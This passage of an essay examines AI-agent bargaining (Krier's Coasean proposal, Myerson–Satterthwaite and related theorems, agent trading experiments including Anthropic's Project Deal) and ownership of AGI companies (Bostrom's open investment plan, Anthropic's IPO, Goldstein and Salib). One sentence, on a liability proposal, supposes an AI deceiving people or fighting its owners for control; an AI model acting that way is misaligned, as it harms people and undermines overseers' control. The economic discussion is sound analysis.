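If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he will not keep the third steer, because he would pay $3 to earn $2. If he owes nothing, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to give it up, and both men gain. He ends up with two steers under either rule. If the third steer earned him $4, he would keep it under either rule, since the farmer would never offer more than $3. In both cases, the law determines who pays whom but not how many steers the rancher keeps.

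Coase objected to asking only how to restrain whoever causes the harm. Keeping the cattle out hurts the rancher, just as letting them in hurts the farmer, and sometimes the cheapest remedy is for the farmer to make way. If a field earns the farmer $2 a year and the cattle do $3 worth of damage to it, a rancher who has to pay for the damage would rather give the farmer $2.50 to leave the field unplanted. A regulator who ordered the rancher to build a fence, at $9 a year, would make the two men spend far more than the conflict was worth.

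All this assumes no transaction costs, an assumption Coase called very unrealistic. He thought economists generally expected too much of regulation, but that it might work better than private deals when many people are affected, as with factory smoke.

### A price for fumes and ugly buildings

Krier expects AI to remove most transaction costs. Each person would have an agent that knows her preferences in detail and negotiates for her with millions of other agents. In his main example, a family has a child with asthma, so its agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to use the street. A delivery truck's agent compares that price with the cost of another route and either pays or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices to zero or pay to clear the way.

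Uniform rules can't account for how strongly they affect different people. When Krier lived in London, his neighbourhood closed its roads to cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants. Under his system, a taxi driver could pay to cut through. An airline can't tell a deadly nut allergy from a mild one, so it serves nuts to everybody. AI agents could report how much each passenger minds and arrange compensation.

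He then considers a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood. Today the outcome depends largely on who has more influence over the planning authority. Under Krier's proposal, the developer's agent would look for a price every homeowner would accept, and the building would go up only if the developer was willing to pay it.

### Homeowners who hold out

A homeowner who knows that the developer needs every signature can demand a very high price. To prevent this, Krier would let homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately tells the software the least she would accept, and the software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Because everyone receives the same payment, he argues, nobody gains by exaggerating, and anyone who does may lose the deal.

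This seems to work only if the club can overrule some of its members. Suppose nine homeowners would accept $20,000 each, and a tenth, who would lose a fine view, needs $60,000. The building would do $240,000 of harm in total, and the developer would pay up to $400,000. If everyone must agree and all are paid equally, the developer has to pay $60,000 each, or $600,000 in total, so the deal fails. If the club can accept the majority's price instead, the building goes up and the tenth owner loses $40,000 against her will. Paying each owner her own figure would cost only $240,000, but then every owner would have a reason to exaggerate.

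Krier's other remedy is a tax on self-declared prices, named after the economist Arnold Harberger. Someone who claimed that her property was worth $10 million in order to block a building would owe $100,000 a year at a 1% rate. This would discourage absurd claims, but moderate exaggeration is harder to prevent. In the usual version of the tax, anyone may buy the property at the declared price. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of somebody buying a house at the lowest price its owner would accept. Raising the price by a dollar earns her five cents a year on average, so if the tax is 2%, she gains three cents by exaggerating. If the tax is 8%, she does better to declare too low a price and risk losing a home she would rather keep. Declaring her true price is her best choice only if the tax is 5%, and the right rate varies from house to house.

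Krier would also make homeowners who block a building compensate the people this hurts, such as tenants who face higher rents. These people are scattered and mostly don't know what they are losing, but their AI agents could calculate the losses and claim them. The idea is attractive, but it reverses the original arrangement, in which the developer had to pay for the homeowners' consent.

### What Krier concedes

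Before agents can bargain over noise, somebody has to decide whether people have a right to make it or a right to quiet. Krier calls this a constitutional choice. He would start with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave any changes to democratic politics, which he hopes agents can improve. Courts have no comparable history of decisions about galaxies.

The choice can also affect which route the truck takes, not only who gets paid. Suppose the detour would cost the trucking company $3. A poor family might demand at least $5 to accept the fumes but be able to pay only $1 to keep the truck away. The truck then takes the detour if the family has a right to clean air, but drives past the child's window if the company has a right to use the road. Krier accepts this point and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights to a rich factory because he needs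 cash. He adds that people tend to demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

Krier therefore wants two kinds of negotiation. Money would decide commercial matters such as delivery routes, while each person would have an equal vote on community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. But the dispute over the ugly building is about a neighbourhood's character, and he lets money decide it. Somebody has to sort disputes into the two kinds before the agents start bargaining, and rich people will often prefer prices where a large majority would prefer a vote.

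Krier also keeps the state. Courts must be able to make the trucking company pay the fee it agreed to. The state must also stop anyone who wants to release a pathogen, because such a person isn't looking for a deal. Krier also leaves to the state any discovery that would let one individual threaten civilisation. A further difficulty, which he takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that governments can't bind themselves by contract, because nobody stands above them to enforce it. He hopes that public records and automated audits would give officials more to lose by breaking their word.

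Distance between galaxies would slow bargaining as well as enforcement. Sending an offer to Andromeda and receiving a reply would take about five million years, however fast the agents think.

### One buyer and one seller

Even if everyone's rights are settled, the courts work and agents negotiate for free, people may still miss deals that would benefit them all, because each has a reason to hide what the deal is worth to her. Economists have never agreed on how well the argument holds up given such complications. Medema (2020) notes that some accept versions of the Coase theorem that others consider demonstrably false.

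Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied the simplest case, with one seller, one buyer and one object. Suppose the object is a snowboard, worth between $0 and $100 to each person, with every value equally likely. Each person knows only her own value. Either may walk away, and nobody else puts in money. They proved that no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the board more than the seller does.

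A broker with enough money could solve the problem by charging the buyer the value the seller reported and paying the seller the value the buyer reported. Neither could get a better price by lying. But if the seller says $40 and the buyer says $70, the broker collects $40 and pays out $70. Counting the pairs who don't trade, he loses $16.67 on average, or a sixth of the range. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy would work, and this one equals the total gain the two people could expect from trading.

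Without a subsidy, even the best possible procedure produces a trade only if the buyer values the board at least $25 more than the seller does, which is a quarter of the range. One simple game performs as well as this. Both people write down a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. To get a better deal, the seller asks for more than the board is worth to her, and the buyer offers less than it is worth to him. A seller who values the board at $40 will ask for $51.67, and a buyer who values it at $60 will offer $48.33, so they don't trade, although they could have shared a gain of $20. A buyer who values it at $70 will offer $55, and they trade at $53.33.

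On the scale from 0 to 1, a gap of size *d* between the two values occurs with a density of 1 − *d*, so larger gaps are less common. The average gain is therefore the integral of *d*(1 − *d*), which is 1/6 if people make every worthwhile trade and 9/64 if they trade only when the gap is at least 1/4. In the second case, they miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades but get 84% of the possible gains, because the trades they miss are the less valuable ones. If that were the only loss from bargaining between two people, it would be a modest one to accept for avoiding a clumsy regulation.

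Faster negotiation can't recover the rest, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's result covers every possible procedure, including one in which both people report to neutral software. An intermediary who wants a profit reduces the gains further, since he earns the most by allowing a trade only when the gap is at least $50. The gains then fall to half of what is possible, and he keeps half of those. A company that owned the only marketplace where agents could meet would be in the same position.

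Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much they have, and found that efficient trade is then often possible. Shared ownership can help too. Suppose the two people each own half of the snowboard. Both report a value, and whoever reports more takes the board and pays the other a third of the higher value. Neither knows beforehand whether she will be buying or selling, so exaggeration is as likely to hurt as to help, and the board always goes to the person who values it more. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, found that for public goods, the success of voluntary bargaining depends closely on who starts with which rights, and that under some arrangements people reach the best outcome only if someone slightly coerces them into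 taking part. A division into separate holdings may therefore be a poor starting point for later bargains.

### Many people who must all agree

Bargaining works much less well in larger groups. Suppose a building would harm each homeowner by somewhere between $0 and $100,000, with every amount equally likely, and the developer can afford $80,000 per homeowner. The average harm is $50,000, so with ten homeowners the building is almost certainly worth more than the harm it does. If the developer offers each homeowner the full $80,000, each has an 80% chance of accepting. All ten would accept about 11% of the time, and fifty homeowners would all accept about once in 70,000 attempts.

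A cleverer scheme may do better than a flat offer in a small group. But Mailath and Postlewaite proved in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990) that, whatever the scheme, the chance of a worthwhile project going ahead falls towards zero as the group grows. They assumed that everyone must agree, and that each person's value is private and unrelated to the others'. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the project is worthwhile. In a large group, one person's report hardly affects the decision, so she may as well claim the greatest possible harm. A scheme can keep her honest only by paying her nearly that much, and the developer can't afford to do this for everybody.

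Krier describes 10,000 residents whose agents form a coalition in a nanosecond and name a single price for a factory's extra pollution. Agents may well be able to collect each resident's price that quickly, but speed doesn't give residents a reason to report their prices honestly. And if the factory needed every resident's consent, it would probably never get it.

Better AI could help more by predicting what people want. If software could place each homeowner's loss within a range $20,000 wide, the developer could offer each of them the top of her range. This would cost about $60,000 per homeowner on average, and all of them would accept. This is probably the strongest reason to think AI could make large bargains work, and it does not depend on agents being good negotiators. However, the software would have to learn about people from data, and Krier wants users to have complete privacy and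 control over what their agents know. A homeowner has a good reason to withhold her data, because a developer who knew exactly what she would accept would offer her no more than that. Somebody would also have to overrule homeowners who insisted that the software had underestimated their loss. Courts already do something similar when a judge decides the value of land that a government has taken.

### Neighbours who stay away

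Even when these difficulties don't arise, people may stay out of the bargaining, as in Dixit and Olson's model. Suppose a filter for a factory chimney costs $450 and is worth $100 to each of ten households. Any five households can buy it for $90 each. A household that joins as the fifth member gains $10, while one that stays out while five others buy the filter gains $100.

If all ten households reason in the same way, each will join with a probability of about 11%. At least five will then join only about once in 400 attempts, although the filter is worth more than twice what it costs. A good outcome is also possible, in which five particular households expect one another to join and the rest to stay away. But Dixit and Olson's warning about small transaction costs still applies to that outcome, since agents can make those costs very low but not zero.

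Free riding arises when the people who suffer from an activity have to pay to stop it, or when owners have to pay for something they all want. It would not affect the family with the asthmatic child, because the truck's operator has to pay them. Assigning rights carefully can therefore prevent some free riding, but it can't make anyone contribute to a new shared good, such as the happy civilisations in Forethought's model. Loyal agents may even make free riding worse. The people in Hong and Lim's experiment may have cooperated partly out of decency or habit, whereas a loyal agent would stay out of the bargaining whenever that was better for its owner.

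### How AI agents have bargained so far

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to greatly reduce the time and effort needed to search and negotiate. An agent could negotiate with dozens of landlords at once, and could start looking for a summer rental eighteen months ahead. Agents could also make better market designs practical. Some job-matching schemes, for example, need every applicant and employer to rank a huge number of options, which few people would do by hand.

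Low transaction costs can also cause new problems. If an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, employers receive so many that they struggle to find the right candidate. A reader made a similar objection to Krier's essay on the blog of the Cosmos Institute, which published it, arguing that some transaction costs are useful because bearing them shows that a person is serious. Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to bring such costs back, perhaps by charging for each post. They also note that many economists expected the internet to make sellers' prices converge, which mostly didn't happen, and they think firms may find new ways to hide prices from agents. They leave open whether people will be better off overall.

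A lot depends on who controls the agents. Shahidi and colleagues compare agents that a platform lends its customers to the shoes at a bowling alley. Such agents are convenient, but the platform may use them to steer people towards the products it prefers. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a response to the chapter, expects consumers to want their own agents and worries that large platforms will refuse to let outside agents talk to theirs. He also asks researchers to compare agents with real people, who often don't know exactly what they want, instead of with a perfect negotiator. The same caution applies to the theorems above, since planning authorities and legislatures also lack information that homeowners keep private.

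In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Krishnan and Imas tested in 2026 whether agents built on language models could trade without money. Each agent started with one good and wanted another that a different agent had. Each could take one action per round, and succeeded if it ended up with the good it wanted. Very small groups bartered successfully, but with eight to twelve agents the success rate fell below 50%. Adding a central planner or letting the agents issue IOUs helped only slightly. The IOUs never came to be used as money, although the models could explain why money would be useful. When Krishnan and Imas set up an exchange where agents could post bids and offers in money, the success rate rose to 100%.

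Part of the difficulty is that the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of agents. Three agents form three pairs, eight form 28, and twelve form 66. Newer models might barter better, since AI has improved quickly. The experiment also doesn't directly test Krier's proposal, which uses money from the start, and the agents had no chance to free-ride because they traded only private goods. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that agents will create the institutions bargaining needs on their own, since people had to build the exchange in this case.

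A more realistic trial, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), went well. Claude models interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent was given $100 to spend. The agents then haggled for a week without asking the employees to approve anything. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later exchanged the goods. Of the participants asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service. Krier's optimism looks justified for ordinary sales between two people.

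Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which it gave some employees a weaker model without telling them. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

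Krier partly anticipates this inequality. He points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and suggests that governments could give people vouchers for agents, at least for important matters. He also relies on competition, expecting users to abandon agents that serve them badly. But the employees with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one of the two mixed markets and the stronger model in the other, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one.

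## Shares or votes: Bostrom's plan for an investor-owned AGI company

Companies that build AI make some choices with a single outcome for everybody, such as how powerful a system to train and when to release it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests letting investors from all over the world take part in those choices. An ordinary company would develop AGI, nearly anyone could buy its shares, and the government of its home country would regulate it. Bostrom sees this as an improved version of what already happens. He intends it for the years before full superintelligence. He says he has no great conviction about it but wants people to be able to compare it with other plans.

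### Who would decide what

In its fullest form, the plan has governments help one American company get ahead of its competitors. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments, including rivals such as China, would all buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Some shares could carry more votes than others. Bostrom's example has classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes a share, and founders might get the shares with the most votes.

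Shareholders would have their usual power to elect directors. The company would decide which products to develop, who could buy them, what they cost and how customers could use them. The American government could stop the company from developing or releasing a dangerous system, set safety standards, vet its staff and tax its profits. The government would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Other governments could regulate AI products inside their own borders and vote any shares they owned.

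A risky project would therefore need the consent of both the company and the government, whereas a government laboratory would need only the government's. Bostrom calls this a dual veto. The veto would protect people less if the company and the government grew too friendly, but he wants them to work unusually closely because ordinary regulation may be too slow for AGI.

### Why a company

Some people want the American government to develop AGI, as it developed the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Bostrom objects that this would shut out the 95.8% of people who are not American, and that Americans might not control the project either. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman learned of it after he became president. A company could raise its money from investors, including rival countries, which might be less desperate to beat or sabotage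 it if they owned part of it.

A project like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments run jointly, would be fairer to other countries. But CERN has few dangerous secrets, while it would be very hard to keep spies out of an AGI laboratory with staff from nearly 200 countries. Bostrom also expects that governments would take a long time to set up such a project.

Intelsat, the consortium that built a worldwide satellite network, comes closer to Bostrom's plan. Member governments held shares and voted roughly in proportion to how much they invested and used the system, though one of its two boards gave each country one vote. Bostrom would also let private individuals invest, partly because rich and influential owners would resist a government that tried to seize the company. He admits that other countries might find a joint body more legitimate and might pay less American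 tax on its profits.

Bostrom also trusts American property law more than American promises to other governments. Britain helped develop the atomic bomb, and Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue full cooperation after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Congress can override even a formal treaty by passing a later law, whereas the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, including property owned by foreigners.

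One of Bostrom's examples shows the limits of that protection. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, and the army seized them after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money, now about $2 billion with interest, because they want the land. A government that seized an AGI company could likewise compensate the foreign shareholders, who would still lose their say in how it is run.

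### Counting dollars and counting people

Bostrom argues that open shareholding would also be more equal than a national project. On the Gini scale of inequality, he puts world wealth at about 0.89 and share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If all Americans had equal stakes in an AGI project and nobody else had any, the figure would be 0.96.

Shares do better in this comparison only because the rival project belongs to one country. When some people share a thing equally and everyone else gets nothing, the Gini coefficient is one minus the owners' share of the population. Americans make up 4.2% of humanity and citizens of the European Union about 5.5%, so a project they all owned equally would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.90, roughly as good as Bostrom's estimate for shares. Adding India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would lower it to about 0.73. Bostrom accepts that more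 inclusive projects are conceivable, but doubts that today's powers would agree to one.

The World Inequality Lab estimates that the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2% of the world's wealth and the richest 1% own about 37%. In a worldwide election, the poorer half would cast 50% of the votes. If influence were proportional to wealth, they would have 2% of it, and the average member of the richest 1% would have more than 900 times as much say as the average member of the poorer half. In practice the poorer half would have even less than 2%, because their wealth is mostly in homes, land and tools that they cannot do without.

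Bostrom replies that these people would have even less influence over an American government project or a privately held company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares on their behalf, if they could find the money.

Bostrom adds that people might not need shares to live well. An investor who ended up with 1,000 galaxies could give everyone alive about ten solar systems by donating 0.1% of them. He does not think people should count on this. Relying on such gifts would also leave them with no say in governing the company, which he gives as a separate reason for selling voting shares to the public.

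### Equal shares that do not stay equal

Suppose a thousand people each start with one share in a company and one vote in their town. Ten of them are keen savers. Each year, the other 990 sell the savers 5% of their remaining shares to pay for things like a new roof or a holiday. After fourteen years the savers own 517 shares, enough to control the company, but they still have only ten votes in the town. Nobody has cheated, and every sale may have pleased both sides.

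The sellers can also harm one another. Suppose a company has a thousand shareholders, each with one share worth $100. A man who controlled the company could divert its business to his other firms, which would gain him $20,000 and cut the value of every share to $70. He offers $105 each for the first 501 shares. Each shareholder knows that her decision will hardly affect whether he succeeds. Her share will be worth $100 if he fails and $70 if he succeeds, so she does better to sell either way. He spends $52,605 and gets shares worth $35,070 as well as his $20,000, which leaves him $2,465 ahead. The 499 shareholders who were too late to sell to him lose $30 each. Altogether, the shareholders and the buyer are $10,000 poorer.

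Takeover law can prevent this. British rules make anyone who reaches 30% of the votes offer to buy everybody else's shares, and this man would lose $15,000 if he had to pay $105 each for all thousand shares. Democracies have a simpler rule that bans the sale of political votes.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares several ways of sharing wealth when machines do most of the work. A government could send people cash, own shares on their behalf, or give them shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling. The paper's reason for such limits resembles the problem with the takeover. If a few people controlled most of the machines, they might gain undue power over everyone else, but a person deciding whether to sell her own share has little reason to consider that.

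### Who is owed a say

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that if democracy is the right way to govern a state, it must also be the right way to govern a business. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, applies this argument to AI companies, whose managers make decisions for a public that never authorised them. Furendal holds that the public must be able to hold the managers to account, even if they want what the public wants. The argument is weaker for a bakery, whose customers can go elsewhere. A decision to release a dangerous AI system is more like a law, because it can affect people who never bought anything from the company.

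A defender of shares can answer that votes are usually equal only within one country. A woman in Nairobi cannot vote in American elections, however much American AI policy affects her, but she could buy a share. This is probably the best argument for Bostrom's plan, and Furendal concedes that nationalising Silicon Valley's giants would leave most of the world without influence. Still, her share would give her a say only over decisions the American government left to the company. American officials can already block some foreign investments or limit the investors' voting rights.

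Owners can also argue that they should decide because they lose money if the company fails. But shareholders can normally lose only what they paid, while an AGI failure could kill people who own nothing. A reader of Bostrom's paper suggested making companies liable for more of the risk, using a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson. The proposal multiplies the damages a company owes for each of eight conditions that contributed to the harm, such as an AI deceiving people or fighting its owners for control. If each condition doubled the damages and all eight applied, the company would owe at least 256 times the harm. Companies might need insurance to cover such claims, though no insurer could compensate people for human extinction.

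Another objection to equal votes is that they don't reflect how much people care. Suppose a hundred people vote on whether a data centre may run its generators at night. Sixty would save $10 each on electricity, and forty who live next door would each put the harm to their sleep at $60. The proposal passes 60 to 40, although it does $2,400 of harm for $600 of benefit. Votes in proportion to shares would not solve this, because they depend on how much people have invested, not how much they care.

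### Paying more for each extra vote

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped to develop, lets people buy extra votes at a total cost equal to the square of the number of votes. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The price of each further vote rises roughly in proportion to the number a person already has, so if everyone thinks a vote is equally likely to decide the result, someone who cares six times as much buys about six times as many. If each of the sixty people buys one vote and each of the forty neighbours buys six, the neighbours win by 240 to 60.

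The credits can be money or an equal allowance for each person. In 2019 Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives gave each member 100 tokens to spread over more than a hundred spending bills. A member could cast ten votes for one bill or five for each of four bills. If voters pay with money, wealth still counts, but much less than with shares, because $10,000 buys 100 votes instead of 10,000.

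The table shows what would happen if each person's votes equalled the square root of her wealth. It uses the World Inequality Lab's estimates and assumes, for simplicity, that everyone within a group is equally rich.

| Group | One vote each | Votes in proportion to wealth | Votes by the square root of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half | 50% | 2% | 14% |
| Next 49% | 49% | 61% | 77% |
| Richest 1% | 1% | 37% | 9% |

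The poorer half would have seven times as much influence as under shares, but still much less than under equal votes. An investor could also get around the rule by dividing $10,000 among 10,000 accounts and buying one vote with each. Somebody would have to check that every account belonged to a different person, as with quadratic funding, which would be even harder if AI systems that can copy themselves had votes.

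### The founders' windfall

When Bostrom wrote his paper, the public could not easily buy shares in Anthropic. In November 2026 the company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that this was the largest stock market launch ever and that up to 20% of the shares were for small investors.

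Wise (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO Live* that each of these shares carries one vote, but that seven people, including the chief executive Dario Amodei, control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. A separate trust elects most of the directors, but Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders leave.

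This arrangement may protect Anthropic from investors who prefer quick profits to caution. It also gives the public a share of the profits with almost no say. Bostrom allows for special founders' shares, but thinks votes as well as profits should ideally be spread widely.

Wei Dai objected to the plan in the comments under Bostrom's paper. Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid signalling that starting another AI company was a good idea. By May 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion. Dai thought that the founders and early investors of AI companies made a catastrophe more likely, and that Bostrom's plan would legitimise giving them enormous wealth or extra influence over the universe. Dai also saw the episode as a problem for strategy-stealing, because people cannot copy a rival's profitable move if they think it is wrong. Even if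 Dai had invested, the manager of a pooled fund would have held the voting rights.

Bostrom answered that people had invested their time and money under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating the proceeds afterwards. Blame might be a better response than confiscation. Governments could still raise taxes on the largest fortunes, for example with an extra 10% tax on gains above $1 trillion, provided rates stayed well below 100%.

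This is a reasonable answer about money, though a founder who gained $2 trillion would pay only $100 billion extra. It is weaker on influence, because a tax on gains need not affect votes that come from a special share. Another commenter worried that the people running a company might design a superintelligence to favour themselves over other shareholders. Bostrom replied that government officials and heads of charities also abuse their positions, and that critics need a reason to think companies are worse. Permanent majority control by founders may be one, since other shareholders could not remove them the way voters can remove an elected official.

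### Making everyone an owner

Furendal considers several ways to give the public partial ownership. Governments could run AI companies themselves or put citizens' representatives on the boards of private ones. Public funds could buy shares, or the law could require companies to pay part of their profits into a citizens' fund as new shares.

One argument for this is that AI companies built their models from humanity's writing and art, a common resource that they turned into private property. In 1797 Thomas Paine argued similarly that people who had lost access to the land should receive a sum of money at 21. A sceptic can answer that text, unlike land, is still there for others after a company has copied it. Furendal replies that the chance to gather so much good human writing so cheaply will never come again. Even if that is right, the argument supports compensation, which a tax could pay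 for without any change of ownership.

Furendal finds it more convincing to argue that public owners would have a seat in the boardroom, where the company makes its decisions. Taxes and regulation work only if governments can stand up to the companies, and a very rich company can lobby against new laws or threaten to move abroad. Trammell and Ho similarly point out that a state that owns shares keeps its votes and dividends wherever the company moves.

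Trammell and Ho also discuss the worry that ordinary people will lose their bargaining power when their labour is no longer needed. Workers can now strike, but a strike would achieve nothing if robots did all the work. As an extreme illustration, they imagine giving each citizen a switch that could shut down some of the machines. Bostrom similarly suggests that countries could each hold a cryptographic key to the company's data centres, which would stop only if, say, two-thirds of the countries withheld their approval.

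Critics of public ownership fear it would slow innovation. Furendal answers that private research has long relied on publicly funded science, and that voters, who might well choose to go fast, should help decide how fast AI develops.

If a public fund invested in the AGI company, citizens would control the fund equally, but the fund would vote according to how many shares it owned, like any other investor. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares on behalf of 0.07% of the world's people. Norwegians own the fund equally, but through it they hold about twenty times as many shares as they would if everyone on Earth had the same number. Bostrom thinks that, ideally, a fund under the United Nations might own part of the AGI company, but that fund would need money from the same governments whose slowness made him prefer a company.

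## Goldstein and Salib's case for markets under democratic government

Bostrom's plan gives people a say in proportion to what they own, but Goldstein and Salib would keep voting power separate from wealth. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), they argue that people should be free to own and trade almost anything, including stars, while elected governments correct market failures. The paper is the fullest attempt to answer the critics while keeping private property.

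Goldstein and Salib ask whether the standard arguments for markets and for democracy would still hold after advanced AI and the settlement of space. They think people who predict permanent oligarchy are repeating a mistake of Karl Marx, who expected industrial capitalism to concentrate wealth until it collapsed. Wages rose instead, and democratic governments built welfare states that nobody in 1850 could have designed. They imagine planets governing themselves within larger federations, with looser rules in federations that cover more territory.

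### Prices and the first division

Their first argument for markets comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Much of the information an economy depends on is in people's heads, and they couldn't write it down. A woman may not know what she would pay to live ten minutes closer to work until she sees two flats at different rents and picks one. AI could process such information far better than Soviet planners did, but someone would still have to offer her that choice to get the information.

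Goldstein and Salib argue that even an AI planner that knew everyone's preferences could not beat a well-functioning market. Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, competitive trade leads to a result in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A government that wants a different distribution of wealth can redistribute money first and then let people trade. But the conditions exclude public goods that people can enjoy without paying for them, so the proof does not cover Forethought's case of a million galaxy owners. Goldstein and Salib accept that their argument depends on the question of market failure.

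Goldstein and Salib are less worried than MacAskill about who gets resources first. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its industry today. An owner who hoards a resource gives others a reason to invent a substitute. In an interview with Forethought, they also doubted that anyone could monopolise a star's energy, because newcomers could always add more solar collectors. This argument fails once someone has claimed the star's whole output.

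Goldstein and Salib think that clear, medium-sized private claims work best, even if people get them on a first-come basis. They expect common ownership to weaken people's reasons to invest, though they note Ostrom's evidence that some communities manage shared resources well. They also worry that equal division among everybody might create what the legal scholar Michael Heller called an anticommons, where so many people have the right to exclude others from a resource that hardly anyone uses it. In a commons, by contrast, nobody has that right, so people overuse the resource, as fishing fleets have done with many fisheries.

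Heller got the idea in Moscow after the fall of the Soviet Union. In *Gridlock Economy*, he recalls that the reformer Yegor Gaidar asked him why shops still had bare shelves a year after privatization, while traders sold all kinds of goods from metal kiosks on the pavement outside. Heller (1998) blamed the way the government had divided the rights to each shop. One body might have the right to sell it, another to lease it and a third to collect the rent, so a merchant needed consent from all of them.

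Suppose a hundred merchants would each like to rent a shop for a day, and the most they would pay ranges evenly from $1 to $100. A single owner earns the most by charging $50, and about half the merchants rent. If nine officials each set a separate fee, each does best to charge $10 when the others also charge $10. A merchant then pays $90 in total, and only about ten rent. The officials collect about $900 between them, compared with about $2,500 for the single owner.

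Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, doubts that divided rights explain the kiosks. A kiosk costs much less than a shop, which mattered to traders who could not borrow, and taxes, corruption and organised crime gave traders reasons to stay small. This objection casts doubt on the best-known example of the anticommons, but not on its logic.

The anticommons argument also has little force at the scale of galaxies. Equal shares would still be whole galaxies, and each owner could build in hers without anyone's consent. Even an equal share of the Sun's output would be more than two thousand times the energy that all of humanity uses now. Holdouts could be a problem near the Sun, where billions of people's collectors would have to share orbits. Farther out, the risk of an anticommons is no reason to prefer first-come claims to equal shares.

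### Owners who all want as much as possible

Trade can undo a bad initial division of resources if the people who start with little can use them better than the people who start with a lot. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse describe a case where trade can't do this. If every owner wants as many galaxies as possible, values each additional galaxy equally and doesn't mind waiting, no exchange of galaxies can benefit both sides, so the initial division stays in place.

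Goldstein and Salib answer that owners can still trade knowledge. One civilisation might specialise in engines and another in turning matter into computers. Both would gain from the time saved, because the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach every year.

This shows that trade can enlarge the total, but the critics also worry about how the total is divided. Suppose one owner's galaxies yield 90 units and another's yield 10, and the smaller owner invents a machine that raises every yield by a fifth. The larger owner would gain 18 units by using it. If the two split that gain equally, the larger owner ends up with 99 units and the smaller with 21, so the smaller owner's share rises from 10% to 17.5%. The smaller owner's share grew because that owner happened to make the invention. If AI systems do the inventing, an owner with nine times as much energy can run nine times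 as many of them and will probably make most of the inventions.

The example of Rockefeller is also less reassuring if people live far longer in future, as Goldstein and Salib expect. The American government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, and Rockefeller died in 1937, having given much of his fortune to his family and to charities. Goldstein and Salib count longer lives as an advantage, since someone who expects to be alive in ten thousand years has selfish reasons to look after the world. But owners who live that long might never have to pass their galaxies on. If the galaxies are badly divided at first, then, their case depends mostly on democracy.

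### Why leaders pay for public goods

Goldstein and Salib use selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003, to explain why democracies supply public goods. The theory assumes that leaders mainly want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. That coalition is roughly half the voters in a democracy, but it may be a few generals in a dictatorship.

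A simple version of the model appears in the University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023). In it, a country has 1,000 citizens, all with some say, and a budget of 1,000 units. The leader can spend 200 units on a dike worth 1 unit to every citizen. If the leader needs 100 supporters, the same money could instead give each of them 2 units, so the supporters prefer the gifts. If the leader needs 501 supporters, each would get only about 0.4 units, so they prefer the dike.

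The leader must also outbid a rival. The rival can promise to build the dike and hand out the other 800 units, but nobody knows who would be in his coalition. Each citizen therefore expects 0.8 units in gifts on average and 1 from the dike, or 1.8 in all. The leader has to match that only for the supporters she needs.

| Supporters the leader needs | Dike | Gift to each supporter | Left for the leader |
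|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | Built | 0.8 | 399 |
| 100 | Not built | 1.8 | 820 |
| 1 | Not built | 1.8 | 998 |

Goldstein and Salib see no reason this would change in space. A leader who needed five billion votes would find it even harder to buy them with gifts.

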